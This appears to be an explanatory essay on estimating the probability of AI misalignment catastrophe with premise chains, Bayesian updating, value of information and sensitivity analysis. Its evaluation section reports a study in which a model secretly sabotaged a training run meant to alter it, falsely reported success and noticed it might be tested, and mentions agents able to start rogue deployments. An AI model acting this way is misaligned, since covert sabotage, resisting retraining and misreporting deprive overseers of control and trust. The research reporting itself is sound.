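# Which evaluation results would most change the estimated probability of a misalignment catastrophe?

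## What is a premise model of AI catastrophe, and what evidence could change it?

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues objectives that its developers and users did not intend. A misalignment catastrophe is a disaster that such systems cause by pursuing those objectives. It does not include deliberate misuse, such as a terrorist planning an attack with a chatbot's help. Most concern is about systems that take power from people and keep it. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, uses the term loss of control for cases in which advanced AI comes to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control".

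No misalignment catastrophe has happened, so nobody can estimate its probability from past cases. Some researchers instead break an argument for catastrophe into premises, the claims that must all be true for that argument to hold. They assign a probability to each premise and combine the numbers. The result is only as good as those guesses, but the method shows which premises people disagree about and which ones new evidence affects.

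### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, sets out a premise model that several later analyses build on. Its argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they model the world well enough to represent what gaining power over people would achieve.

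| Premise | What must be true by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Developers can build such systems at an affordable cost | 0.65 | 0.650 |
| Incentives | Developers have strong reasons to build them | 0.80 | 0.520 |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 0.40 | 0.208 |
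| Harmful power-seeking | Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 0.65 | 0.135 |
| Scaling to disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 0.40 | 0.054 |
| Existential catastrophe | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.051 |

Carlsmith, loosely following the philosopher Toby Ord, defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures human civilisation could realistically have, whether or not it kills anyone.

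The feasibility figure is a personal 2021 forecast of AI progress. The doubt about incentives comes mainly from the possibility that collections of narrow, specialised systems could perform most tasks without any of them planning in the relevant way. Carlsmith expects alignment to be difficult because current methods select systems for measured behaviour, while developers do not directly control or understand the objectives that produce it. But strong selection against visible power-seeking during training might greatly reduce the problem, and the prediction that a system will hide its aims well enough to pass inspection is fairly specific. The next two premises depend heavily on how people respond. Carlsmith expects smaller accidents to give warning before a trillion-dollar one. He notes that a trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is still far less damage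 than the end of human control would involve.

The product of the six premises' probabilities is 5.1%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that do not fit all six premises, and in May 2022 revised the overall estimate to above 10%. Low-end inputs gave a total of about 1% and high-end inputs about 40%, and Carlsmith's central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on mood and which considerations were most salient.

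Multiplying the figures is legitimate only because each one is a conditional probability, the probability of one claim on the assumption that certain others are true. For two claims A and B the rule is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

and it extends to any number of claims, as long as each figure assumes all the claims before it. The 0.65 for harmful power-seeking is therefore not the chance that AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. That chance, by this route, is the running product at the fourth row, 13.5%. The 0.65 applies only to futures in which capable systems are feasible, developers badly want them and safe ones are much harder to build. Changing the assumptions changes the number. In a shorter version of the argument Carlsmith leaves out the incentives premise and lowers alignment difficulty from 40% to 35%, because developers with weaker incentives would less often find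 a flawed system attractive to deploy.

A model that multiplies the probabilities of its premises in this way is a premise chain. Critics of this form suspect, among other things, that adding premises drives the total probability down. Premise chains also make it awkward to account for a consideration that affects two premises at once. For example, Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the leading defences of alignment difficulty and of harmful power-seeking both rely on the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, and that nobody has shown AI systems would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. A reader persuaded by this argument has to remember to lower the probabilities of both premises.

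A network model represents premises and their causes as nodes and draws an arrow wherever one influences another, so evidence on one node can change several others. If the model had a node for the usefulness of power, with arrows to both premises, Thorstad's argument would be entered once, at that node, and would lower the probability of both. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, an article from the Modelling Transformative AI Risks project, puts Carlsmith's premises into an interactive network diagram, alongside broader considerations such as the record of past technologies. The core of that diagram is still close to a chain, because it multiplies six assessments and treats the uncertainty in each as independent of the rest.

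### Two kinds of test

Researchers can't test whether humanity will lose power by 2070, but they can test narrower claims that the premises depend on. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises to such claims, including the claim that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or deployment. Two kinds of test supply much of the evidence about these claims.

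An autonomy evaluation measures what an AI system can do over long tasks without human help. The standard example is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, defines in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which that chance is 50%. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works; an agent with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task much faster than a person would. By May 2026 METR was warning that these tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.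 In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were rapidly getting better at AI research and development and that these capabilities were becoming harder to measure. METR's update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

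A propensity evaluation measures what a system tends to do when it has a choice. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed models in a simulated AI company as the main research agent on a project. The next training run would remove the model's internal representations of introspection. The agent learns from old messages that it objected to this run and that the project lead overruled it. It can comply, refuse, intervene openly or tamper in secret. In one transcript, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced the run's data with zeros, reported that everything had succeeded, and admitted the change only when the project lead questioned it directly.

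The researchers ran the scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without permission in 19 runs, 11 of them covertly. Kimi K2.6 intervened covertly once, and the other ten models never intervened covertly. Models from several companies often intervened openly without permission.

Lynch and colleagues went looking for failures and tuned the scenario on a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a low rate for another model may only mean that they did not find the version in which that model would fail. Gemini also remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test. By the Wilson formula, which the researchers use for their error bars, zero covert acts in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 16% in the same scenario.

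The two kinds of test are complementary. Song and colleagues write that evaluators need to know a system's dangerous capabilities to assess the hazard, and its propensities to assess how likely those capabilities are to cause harm. They add that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

### How far one result moves the total

Bayes's rule gives the size of the change. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

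new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the result is if the premise is true than if it is false.

The premise that alignment is difficult starts at a probability of 0.40, or odds of 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67. Suppose a developer checks its newest model for covert sabotage, and the chance of finding some is 0.6 if the premise is true and 0.3 if it is false (both figures are invented for illustration). Finding sabotage then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.3 = 2. This doubles the odds to 1.33, a probability of 0.57, and raises the total from 5.1% to 7.3% if the other five figures stay the same. A clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 / 0.7 = 0.57, which lowers the premise's probability to 0.28 and the total to 3.5%.

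Before running the test, the developer should expect to find sabotage with probability 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.42. Weighting the two possible totals by 42% and 58% gives 5.1% again. This always happens, because someone who expects a test to raise their estimate on average should have raised it already. How useful a test is therefore depends on how far apart its possible results would push the total. If a safe model and a dangerous one would pass equally often, the likelihood ratio of a pass is 1 and the total does not change.

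The 0.6 and the 0.3 are the weak point because people have to estimate them by judgment. Measuring them would require a collection of worlds in which alignment had turned out to be hard and another in which it had turned out to be easy. Two careful readers of the same transcripts can reach quite different totals.

### Today's model and all future AI

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes its own assessments of misalignment risk. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that the models the company had deployed by summer 2025 carried "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. In August 2026 the company raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* by ai.rud.is (2026).

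These verdicts are compatible with Carlsmith's 5% or 10% because they cover different risks. Anthropic assessed particular models, behind particular safeguards, at a particular time, while Carlsmith estimated the risk from every sufficiently capable system that anyone builds before 2070. Experts in 2025 also distinguished between current and future AI. Song and colleagues report broad agreement that the AI of that time lacked the capabilities for a loss of control, but wide disagreement about the next several years.

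The August 2026 assessment is also a kind of premise model, with a narrower target. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), an outside reader's account, describes how Anthropic separates misalignment it has already observed from misalignment it may have missed. For each type, Anthropic combines, roughly, the chance that the problem exists, the harm it could do and the chance that safeguards fail to stop it. Much of the assessment depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to evade oversight without leaving evidence. Part of it also depends on the models not yet being capable enough to carry out a catastrophic plan, and that part stops holding as they improve.

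METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also reached a conclusion specific to its date, about AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, in which they run without human knowledge or permission, but not the means to make them highly robust. METR expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

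Risk from current models contributes to long-run risk. Anthropic prioritizes cases in which a current model greatly raises the likelihood of major harm from later, more powerful systems, for example by poisoning their training data. But a test of a current model is direct evidence only about that model. Applying the result to Carlsmith's premises requires a judgement about how closely later systems will resemble the tested one.

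The worked example shows how much that step can weaken the evidence. Suppose the sabotage test is perfect and always shows correctly whether this one model sabotages covertly. A positive result still raises the probability of the alignment-difficulty premise only from 0.40 to 0.57, because the 0.6 and 0.3 now reflect how loosely one model's behaviour is tied to the difficulty of aligning all later models. An imperfect test raises it less. If the test catches 80% of sabotaging models and wrongly flags 10% of the others, a positive result has a probability of 0.52 when the premise is true and 0.31 when it is false. The likelihood ratio drops to about 1.7, and the total rises to 6.8% instead of 7.3%.

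Carlsmith notes that timelines affect how much evidence present-day systems provide about future risks. If the dangerous systems are two years away and come from similar training, we can learn a good deal about them from today's failures. We can probably learn less if they are thirty years away, because developers may have replaced the training methods several times by then.

### Importance, uncertainty and cost

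Premises differ in how much they matter to the total probability, how uncertain they are, and how easily research could reduce that uncertainty, and a premise can rank high on one of these and low on another. The last premise, that human disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, matters as much as any in the sense that the total falls to zero if it is false. But Carlsmith gives it a probability of 0.95, and most of the figures Open Philanthropy collected from other researchers were also close to 1, so there is little uncertainty left for research to reduce.

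In *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, the same reviewers' estimates for feasibility, by contrast, were spread almost evenly from 0 to 1. The article treats this uncertainty about what the probability should be as a sign of how far new information could move a belief. Some of the relevant information can also be gathered quickly. METR says that a time-horizon measurement typically takes at least one to two weeks. Scaling to disempowerment, at 0.40, is also very uncertain, but the most informative observation would be how governments and companies behave after AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage, which no evaluator can stage.

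## How is it calculated which premise matters most?

The simplest kind of sensitivity analysis changes each of a model's inputs by the same small proportion and measures how much the output changes. It ranks all six of Carlsmith's premises equally, because the total is the product of their probabilities, so lowering any one of them by a tenth lowers the total by a tenth. For example, if the probability for alignment difficulty falls from 0.40 to 0.36, the total falls from 5.1% to 4.6%. The total also falls to 4.6% if the probability that disempowerment is an existential catastrophe falls from 0.95 to 0.855.

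Moving every premise by the same number of percentage points breaks the tie. Raising alignment difficulty by five points adds 0.64 points to the total, while raising the last premise by five points adds 0.27. But this comparison isn't fair either, because a rise from 0.40 to 0.45 is a modest change of mind, while a rise from 0.95 to 1 means becoming certain. To rank the premises, we have to know how far each one could realistically move.

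### Learning one premise for certain

Suppose we could learn with certainty whether one premise is true, and that the answer left the other five probabilities unchanged. The question has to match the conditional probability in the chain, so for harmful power-seeking it would assume that the first three premises are true.

P is the total probability, and p is the probability of the premise. If the premise is false, the total drops to 0. If it is true, 1 replaces p in the product, so the total becomes P / p. The table applies this to Carlsmith's figures.

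| Premise | Probability (p) | Chance of learning it is false | Total if false | Total if true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 0.65 | 35% | 0% | 7.9% |
| Incentives | 0.80 | 20% | 0% | 6.4% |
| Alignment difficulty | 0.40 | 60% | 0% | 12.8% |
| Harmful power-seeking | 0.65 | 35% | 0% | 7.9% |
| Scaling to disempowerment | 0.40 | 60% | 0% | 12.8% |
| Existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 5% | 0% | 5.4% |

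Alignment difficulty and scaling to disempowerment matter most. If either premise is true, the total rises from 5.1% to 12.8%, and each has a 60% chance of being false, which would reduce the total to zero. They tie because the calculation depends only on a premise's probability, not on its subject or its place in the chain. The last premise would also reduce the total to zero if false, but the chance of that is only 5%. If it is true, the estimate barely changes.

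The calculated zeros are too low, because the chain leaves out catastrophes that do not fit all six premises. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity despite weak incentives. Still, Carlsmith would be much less worried, at least about the next half-century, if he learned that a premise was false.

### Why the expected estimate stays the same

We can't rank premises by how much we expect the total to change on average, because that average is always zero, as it was for the sabotage test. For alignment difficulty, 0.40 × 12.8% + 0.60 × 0% is 5.1% again. For any question C and any outcome U, the general rule is:

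P(U) = P(C) × P(U given C) + P(not C) × P(U given not C)

The left side is today's estimate, and the right side is the average of the two later estimates, weighted by how likely each answer is. Anyone whose figures break this rule holds inconsistent beliefs.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues for the Forecasting Research Institute, quotes a forecaster who noticed such an inconsistency. The study brought together people with very different views of AI risk. This forecaster had put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at one in 100 million. On a call, the forecaster guessed that there was perhaps a 50% chance of changing that figure within seven years, and that any change would almost certainly be upwards. The forecaster then said "maybe that means my forecast is too low" and proposed multiplying it by ten.

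The rule also limits how much any one answer can raise an estimate. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) points out that the estimate after a yes cannot exceed P(U) / P(C). For a premise, the estimate after a yes equals this limit, because within the chain no catastrophe can happen without the premise. For example, 5.1% / 0.40 gives the 12.8% in the table.

The limit is severe for people with very low estimates. McCaslin and colleagues imagine someone called Adeeb, who puts the risk at one in a million. Adeeb has to believe there is at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever learning something that raises the estimate to 0.1%. Hardly any question can look informative to Adeeb in absolute terms, so comparing Adeeb with a more worried forecaster requires a scale that accounts for their different starting estimates.

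### Entropy and the value of information

To compare how far different questions could move an estimate, the Forecasting Research Institute uses a measure based on entropy, which expresses how uncertain we are about an outcome. For an event with probability q, the entropy is

H(q) = −q × log(q) − (1 − q) × log(1 − q)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. The entropy of a yes-or-no question is highest, at 1 bit, when the probability of "yes" is 0.5, and it is 0 when the answer is certain. The catastrophe in Carlsmith's chain has a probability of 5.1% and so an entropy of 0.292 bits.

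The value of information of a question is the entropy before the answer minus the average entropy after it:

value of information = H(U) − [P(C) × H(U given C) + P(not C) × H(U given not C)]

Here H(U given C) means the entropy of the catastrophe once we know the answer is yes. If the alignment difficulty premise is false, the probability of catastrophe is 0 and so is the entropy. If it is true, the probability is 12.8% and the entropy is 0.553 bits. The weighted average entropy is 0.40 × 0.553 + 0.60 × 0 = 0.221 bits, so the value of information is 0.292 − 0.221 = 0.071 bits.

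A yes would leave us less certain than before, because 12.8% is closer to 50% than 5.1% is. A single answer can increase entropy, but the average over all possible answers, weighted by their probabilities, is never higher than the entropy we started with.

Learning for certain whether the catastrophe happens would remove all 0.292 bits of uncertainty, so that is the most information any question can provide. Dividing a question's value of information by this maximum gives its share of maximum information. The share is 0.071 / 0.292, or about 24%, for alignment difficulty and the same for scaling to disempowerment. It is about 11% each for feasibility and harmful power-seeking, which both have a probability of 0.65. It is about 6% for incentives and about 1% for the last premise.

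Within the model, the six answers together would settle the question completely, but their individual shares add up to 78%. The remaining 22% is information that only combinations of answers provide. A premise becomes more worth investigating as the others turn out to be true. For example, if we first learned that the feasibility premise was true, the estimated probability of catastrophe would rise to 7.9%, and the value of then learning about alignment difficulty would rise from 0.071 to 0.112 bits.

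Rosenberg and colleagues write the same measure in another form, which shows how much each answer contributes. If P is the estimate before an answer and q the estimate after it, that answer carries this much information:

D = q × log(q / P) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / (1 − P))

Statisticians call D the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The value of information is the average of D over the possible answers. Learning that alignment is difficult carries 0.063 bits, and learning that it is not carries 0.076. After weighting by 0.40 and 0.60 these come to 0.025 and 0.046, and the sum is again 0.071. Nearly two-thirds of what we expect to learn about catastrophe from this premise comes from the possibility that alignment turns out not to be so hard. (A footnote in McCaslin and colleagues equates D with the fall in entropy for a single answer. That can't be right, since here a yes has a positive D and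 raises the entropy. The two are equal only on average.)

### A check on the formula

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the measure with an invented forecaster, Alice, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show that it can replicate itself and avoid shutdown. Her estimate will rise to 28% if it does and fall to 15.7% if it does not.

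Her entropy starts at 0.722 bits. It would be 0.855 after a yes and 0.627 after a no, so the average is 0.35 × 0.855 + 0.65 × 0.627 = 0.707. The value of information is the difference, 0.015 bits, which is 2.08% of her starting entropy. Rosenberg and colleagues report the same share. They give the value as 0.0045 because they use logarithms to base 10, which doesn't change the share.

Alice's question has a share of only 2%, but it is about as informative as some of the highest-ranked questions that the more worried forecasters in the study answered. Carlsmith's premises have much larger shares because each share assumes an infallible answer to the whole premise, which no real observation provides. Imperfect tests lose most of a premise's value. The sabotage test in the earlier worked example, which moved the total to 7.3% or 3.5%, has a share of only about 1.7%. Fully resolving the premise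 it concerns, alignment difficulty, would be worth 24%, but the test shifts that premise only to 0.57 or 0.28.

A premise's share also depends on assumptions that are easy to overlook. Suppose, in line with Carlsmith's remark about catastrophes outside the chain, that one percentage point of risk has nothing to do with alignment difficulty. The total is then 6.1%, and learning that the alignment-difficulty premise is false lowers it to 1% instead of 0. That cuts the premise's share from 24% to about 16%, because the difference between 1% and 0 is large on a logarithmic scale.

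Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure, which emphasizes small probabilities, because many of their forecasters gave very low estimates. In their view, a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. Someone who disagrees could use the expected squared change in the estimate, divided by its maximum possible value. On Carlsmith's figures, this gives 8% for each premise at 0.40, 3% for those at 0.65, 1.4% for incentives and 0.3% for the last premise. The order is the same, but the top share is only a third as large. I would put little weight on the 24% figure, and more on the fact that premises at 0.40 come first under both measures.

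### When evidence moves a premise part of the way

Real evidence usually shifts a premise without settling it. If new evidence typically moves a premise by an amount s, and the other premises stay where they are, the total moves by

P × s / p

Suppose research typically moves alignment difficulty by 0.20 in either direction. The total then moves by 5.1% × 0.20 / 0.40, or 2.6 percentage points. If research on the last premise typically moves it by 0.03, the total moves by 0.16 percentage points. Research on alignment difficulty therefore moves the total about sixteen times as much, even though changing either premise by 10% of its value has the same effect.

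The formula multiplies P / p, which is how strongly the total responds to the premise, by s, which is how far the premise could move. P / p can be calculated from the chain, but s can change the ranking. If feasibility could move by 0.30 and alignment difficulty by only 0.10, the total would move by 2.4 percentage points for feasibility and 1.3 for alignment difficulty. Feasibility ranks first whenever its s is more than about 1.6 times that of alignment difficulty.

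### Importance measures in nuclear safety

Nuclear regulators faced a similar problem, since a power plant has many components that can fail and they wanted to know which deserve the most attention. *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), defined two measures for this purpose. Risk reduction worth helps identify the improvements that would most reduce the risk, and risk achievement worth helps identify the features that the plant most needs to keep in working order.

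Risk achievement worth is the risk with a component failed, divided by the present risk. Risk reduction worth is the present risk divided by the risk if the component never failed. Engineers also use the Birnbaum measure, which is the risk with the component failed minus the risk with it working, and the Fussell–Vesely measure, which is roughly the fraction of the present risk that involves the component's failure.

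These measures can be applied to a premise chain by treating each premise as a safeguard that fails if the premise is true. Catastrophe happens only if all six safeguards fail. The Birnbaum measure of a premise is P / p − 0, which is the "total if true" column of the table. It is 12.8 percentage points for alignment difficulty and 5.4 for the last premise. Risk achievement worth is 1 / p, or 2.5 for alignment difficulty and 1.05 for the last premise. These two measures rank the premises in the same order.

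The other two measures, Fussell–Vesely and risk reduction worth, rank all six premises equally. All the risk in the chain involves every premise, so each has a Fussell–Vesely value of 1. *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs* (Laitonen and Niemelä, 2014) gives the conversion to risk reduction worth as 1 / (1 − Fussell–Vesely), which is infinite for all six. These values make sense if the aim is prevention, because making any one premise false would remove all the risk in the chain, but they don't help in deciding which premise to study.

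Laitonen and Niemelä, who work for Finland's nuclear regulator, emphasise that the choice of measure depends on the decision. Finding a plant's weak points is a different task from scheduling its maintenance. According to the NRC's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, regulatory work mostly uses Fussell–Vesely and risk achievement worth, and only occasionally Birnbaum. For premises, the Birnbaum measure is the most useful of the four because multiplying it by s gives the expected size of the shift in the total.

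But none of the four contains s. Engineers calculate them with the failure probabilities held at fixed values. That is reasonable for a valve with a long service record, but there is no comparable record for estimating the probability that alignment is difficult.

### Second-order uncertainty

The missing input is second-order uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what probability a premise should have. Suppose one coin is fair and another has either two heads or two tails, but we don't know which. Before the first toss, the chance of heads is 0.5 for both. Inspecting the fair coin leaves that probability at 0.5, while inspecting the other moves it to 0 or 1. Similarly, a probability of 0.40 for a premise doesn't show how far new evidence could move it.

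Assuming we could become fully certain about a premise, as in the first table, treats it like the second coin, where we could in principle resolve all the uncertainty. If some of the uncertainty is closer to a coin toss, such as how a particular government happens to respond in a crisis, then research before the event can bring us only part of the way to certainty.

Carlsmith made a rough attempt to include this kind of uncertainty by drawing each premise's probability from a range between a low and a high value. The resulting totals varied somewhat less than the 1% to 40% he got by setting every premise low or every premise high, as expected, since separate draws seldom all land at the same end. Carlsmith warns that the method misses some correlations between premises, so the narrower range may understate the uncertainty.

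Variance-based sensitivity analysis takes the same idea further. It treats each premise's probability as uncertain, with some standard deviation s, and works out how much of the variance in the total comes from each premise. If the uncertainties are independent and c stands for s / p, the share of variance for a given premise is

c² / [(1 + c₁²) × (1 + c₂²) × … × (1 + c₆²) − 1]

where c₁ to c₆ are the values for the six premises. The next table uses Carlsmith's probabilities with illustrative spreads. The spread for feasibility is 0.29, the standard deviation of a uniform distribution from 0 to 1, because the reviewers' estimates mentioned earlier were spread almost evenly over that range. The other five are invented.

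| Premise | Probability (p) | Assumed spread (s) | Typical shift in total, in points | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 0.65 | 0.29 | 2.3 | 20% |
| Incentives | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.6 | 2% |
| Alignment difficulty | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2.6 | 25% |
| Harmful power-seeking | 0.65 | 0.15 | 1.2 | 5% |
| Scaling to disempowerment | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2.6 | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.2 | 0.1% |

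Feasibility and harmful power-seeking have the same probability and tied in the first table. Here feasibility accounts for nearly four times as much of the variance, only because its spread is wider. The shares add up to about 76%, and the rest comes from premises varying together. With these spreads, the total probability has a standard deviation of 5.2 percentage points, which is slightly more than the total probability itself.

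Disagreement among reviewers is an imperfect guide to s. Ten confident reviewers can give widely spread estimates even though none expects to change their mind. Reviewers can also all agree on 0.40 while each knows very little. And although a large s shows that there is much to learn, it doesn't show that a study could provide the answer in time. Forecasters can avoid some of these difficulties by stating directly, as Alice does, what their estimate would be after each possible answer.

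### Belief and plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that probabilities are the wrong tool for much of this uncertainty. It recommends separating the evidence for a claim, the evidence against it and what we do not know.

In Lohn's example, we have seen only three sides of a six-sided die. One has a star and two are blank. Belief, in the technical sense, is the strength of the evidence for a claim. We know of one star on six sides, so the belief that the next roll shows a star is 1/6. Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against the claim. We know two sides are blank, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6. Someone asked for a probability might reasonably say 1/3, since one of the three sides we have seen has a star.

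Lohn writes such a judgement as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. For the die, they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of the first two, so very different triplets can give the same probability. Both [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] give 0.25, but the plausibility of catastrophe is 0.25 for the first and 0.997 for the second.

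The third number in the triplet matters most for ranking premises. Suppose two forecasters both estimate alignment difficulty at 0.40. One has the triplet [0.40, 0.60, 0], which claims all the relevant evidence is already in, so she should not expect research to change her estimate. The other has [0.04, 0.06, 0.90], which means he has hardly any evidence. If we treat belief (0.04) and plausibility (0.94) as the limits on his future estimate, Carlsmith's total could fall to 0.5% or rise to 12.1%.

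Lohn cautions against always reading belief and plausibility as limits on a probability, because that interpretation can fail when an analyst combines conflicting sources. The method of combining sources also greatly affects the result. In one of Lohn's examples, two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each judgement is ignorance, the combined belief is 0.32 and the plausibility is 1. If the experts instead assign the rest to there being no catastrophe, their judgements partly conflict. Dempster's rule, a standard method, discards the conflicting part and rescales what is left, which makes both belief and plausibility 0.042. Yager's rule, another standard method, counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a belief of 0.03 and a plausibility of 0.32.

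Lohn acknowledges that such varied results are an important shortcoming, and that experts may estimate these quantities less accurately because they have had less practice with them. Probability distributions, like the spreads in the second table, are more familiar, but Lohn objects that they give uncertainty a definite shape that is rarely justified. This is a fair criticism of the invented spreads above. But a triplet still requires judgement, since someone has to choose whether ignorance is 0.90 or 0.60, and the probability of 0.25 in [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] depends on the ratio of two tiny numbers.

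Lohn proposes that policymakers keep asking experts for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is that an event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not. Asking these questions about each premise separately would help distinguish a probability of 0.40 that reflects a balance of good evidence from one that reflects very little evidence.

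## Does the ranking survive a change of model?

On Carlsmith's figures, alignment difficulty and scaling to disempowerment tie as the premises most worth learning about. That ranking comes from a model in which a catastrophe happens only if all six premises are true. Other analysts have treated the uncertainty differently, split the argument into different premises, or added other ways a catastrophe could happen, and some of these changes alter the ranking.

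### A ranking based on survey answers

In 2022 a health economist writing under a pseudonym asked 42 readers of online AI-risk forums to assign probabilities to a version of Carlsmith's premises. The analysis assumed that advanced AI would arrive, so it left out the feasibility premise. The economist added a premise that nobody deliberately instructs the AI to wipe out humanity, to exclude misuse from the total.

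The economist then built 5,000 artificial forecasts. Each was the product of six answers, one per question, with a respondent picked at random for each question. About half of the forecasts were below 3%, but around 5% were 50% or higher.

The economist summarised these totals using the geometric mean of odds, which is found by converting each of the n probabilities to odds, multiplying the odds together, taking the nth root and converting the result back to a probability. This gave 1.6%. Averaging the answers to each question first and then multiplying the six averages gave 18.7%. The economist concluded that people who multiply single best guesses overestimate the risk by almost a factor of ten.

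The same simulation produced a ranking of premises. The economist called a combination "safe" if its total was below 3% and "dangerous" if it was above 35%, then compared the answers in each group. The answers on incentives were nearly the same in both, so learning more about incentives would hardly help us tell which group we are in. Answers of 20% or less on alignment difficulty were common in safe combinations and almost absent from dangerous ones.

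Two premises separated the groups best. One was that nobody orders the AI to exterminate humanity. A low probability for this premise is not reassuring, because it means that someone probably does give the order. The other was scaling to disempowerment, which means that people could not contain an AI system that was already seeking power. A probability below about 50% for this premise pointed towards a safe combination. The economist therefore recommended research on containment, which the comparison supports, but the essay's closing recommendations instead give the ease of alignment as the best early indicator.

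### Why uncertainty lowers the median but not the mean

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* reproduces the fall in the estimate. It starts from Carlsmith's 5% and gradually adds uncertainty around each of the six probabilities. The median total drops to about 0.75%, but the mean hardly moves, so the fall is not good news.

A smaller example shows why. Suppose a catastrophe needs two premises, and each has a probability of either 0.1 or 0.9, with equal chances. The total is then 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%, all equally likely. The median is 9%, but the mean is 25%, exactly what we would get by giving both premises a probability of 0.5. In general, for two uncertain probabilities x and y,

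mean of (x × y) = (mean of x) × (mean of y) + covariance of x and y

and the covariance is zero if the two are independent.

The mean is the right figure for someone deciding how to act. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, the chance of catastrophe is 25%, and a bet should use that number. The economist had borrowed the simulation method from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord on why we have not detected any alien civilisations. That paper estimates whether the number of civilisations in our galaxy is below one, so it matters how much of the distribution lies at the very bottom. A catastrophe forecast is a single probability, so uncertainty about it can be handled by averaging the possible values.

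The survey data fit this explanation. The plain mean of the 5,000 totals was 9.65%, and multiplying the plain average answer to each question gives 9.7%. The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% therefore comes from the choice of average. The geometric mean of odds gives great weight to answers near 0% or 100%. For example, it averages 50%, 99% and 99.99% to 99%, while the plain average is 83%. Using it for each question raised the product from 9.7% to 18.7%, while using it for the totals lowered their average from 9.65% to 1.6% because many of them were tiny.

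A more serious problem is that the simulation mixed different people's answers as if they were unrelated. When the economist multiplied each respondent's own answers instead, the plain mean was 17.3%. Some of the difference comes from missing answers, but people who were pessimistic about one premise also tended to be pessimistic about others. Ignoring that correlation can greatly lower the mean. For example, if one expert gives 10% to each of the six premises and another gives 99%, their totals are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Drawing each premise at random from one expert or the other gives a mean of 2.6%.

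Part of the ranking survives, because it does not depend on which average summarises the totals. When the economist dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the geometric mean rose to about 7%, and only the answers on containment still varied by a factor of ten or more. The 14 respondents who called themselves experts thought containment would fail about three times in four, while the others put the odds at roughly even. This gap accounted for almost all of the difference between the two groups' totals. The survey is therefore decent evidence that these respondents disagreed most about containment, but much weaker evidence that containment is the premise most worth studying, because disagreement doesn't show how far research could change anyone's answer.

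### Dividing the argument at different points

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* suggests a shorter version of Carlsmith's argument, partly because a long chain of premises is more likely to leave out alternative routes to catastrophe. The shorter version merges feasibility and incentives into one premise about whether developers build the systems. It keeps alignment difficulty as a separate premise and merges the last three into one about the chance of a takeover if the systems are misaligned.

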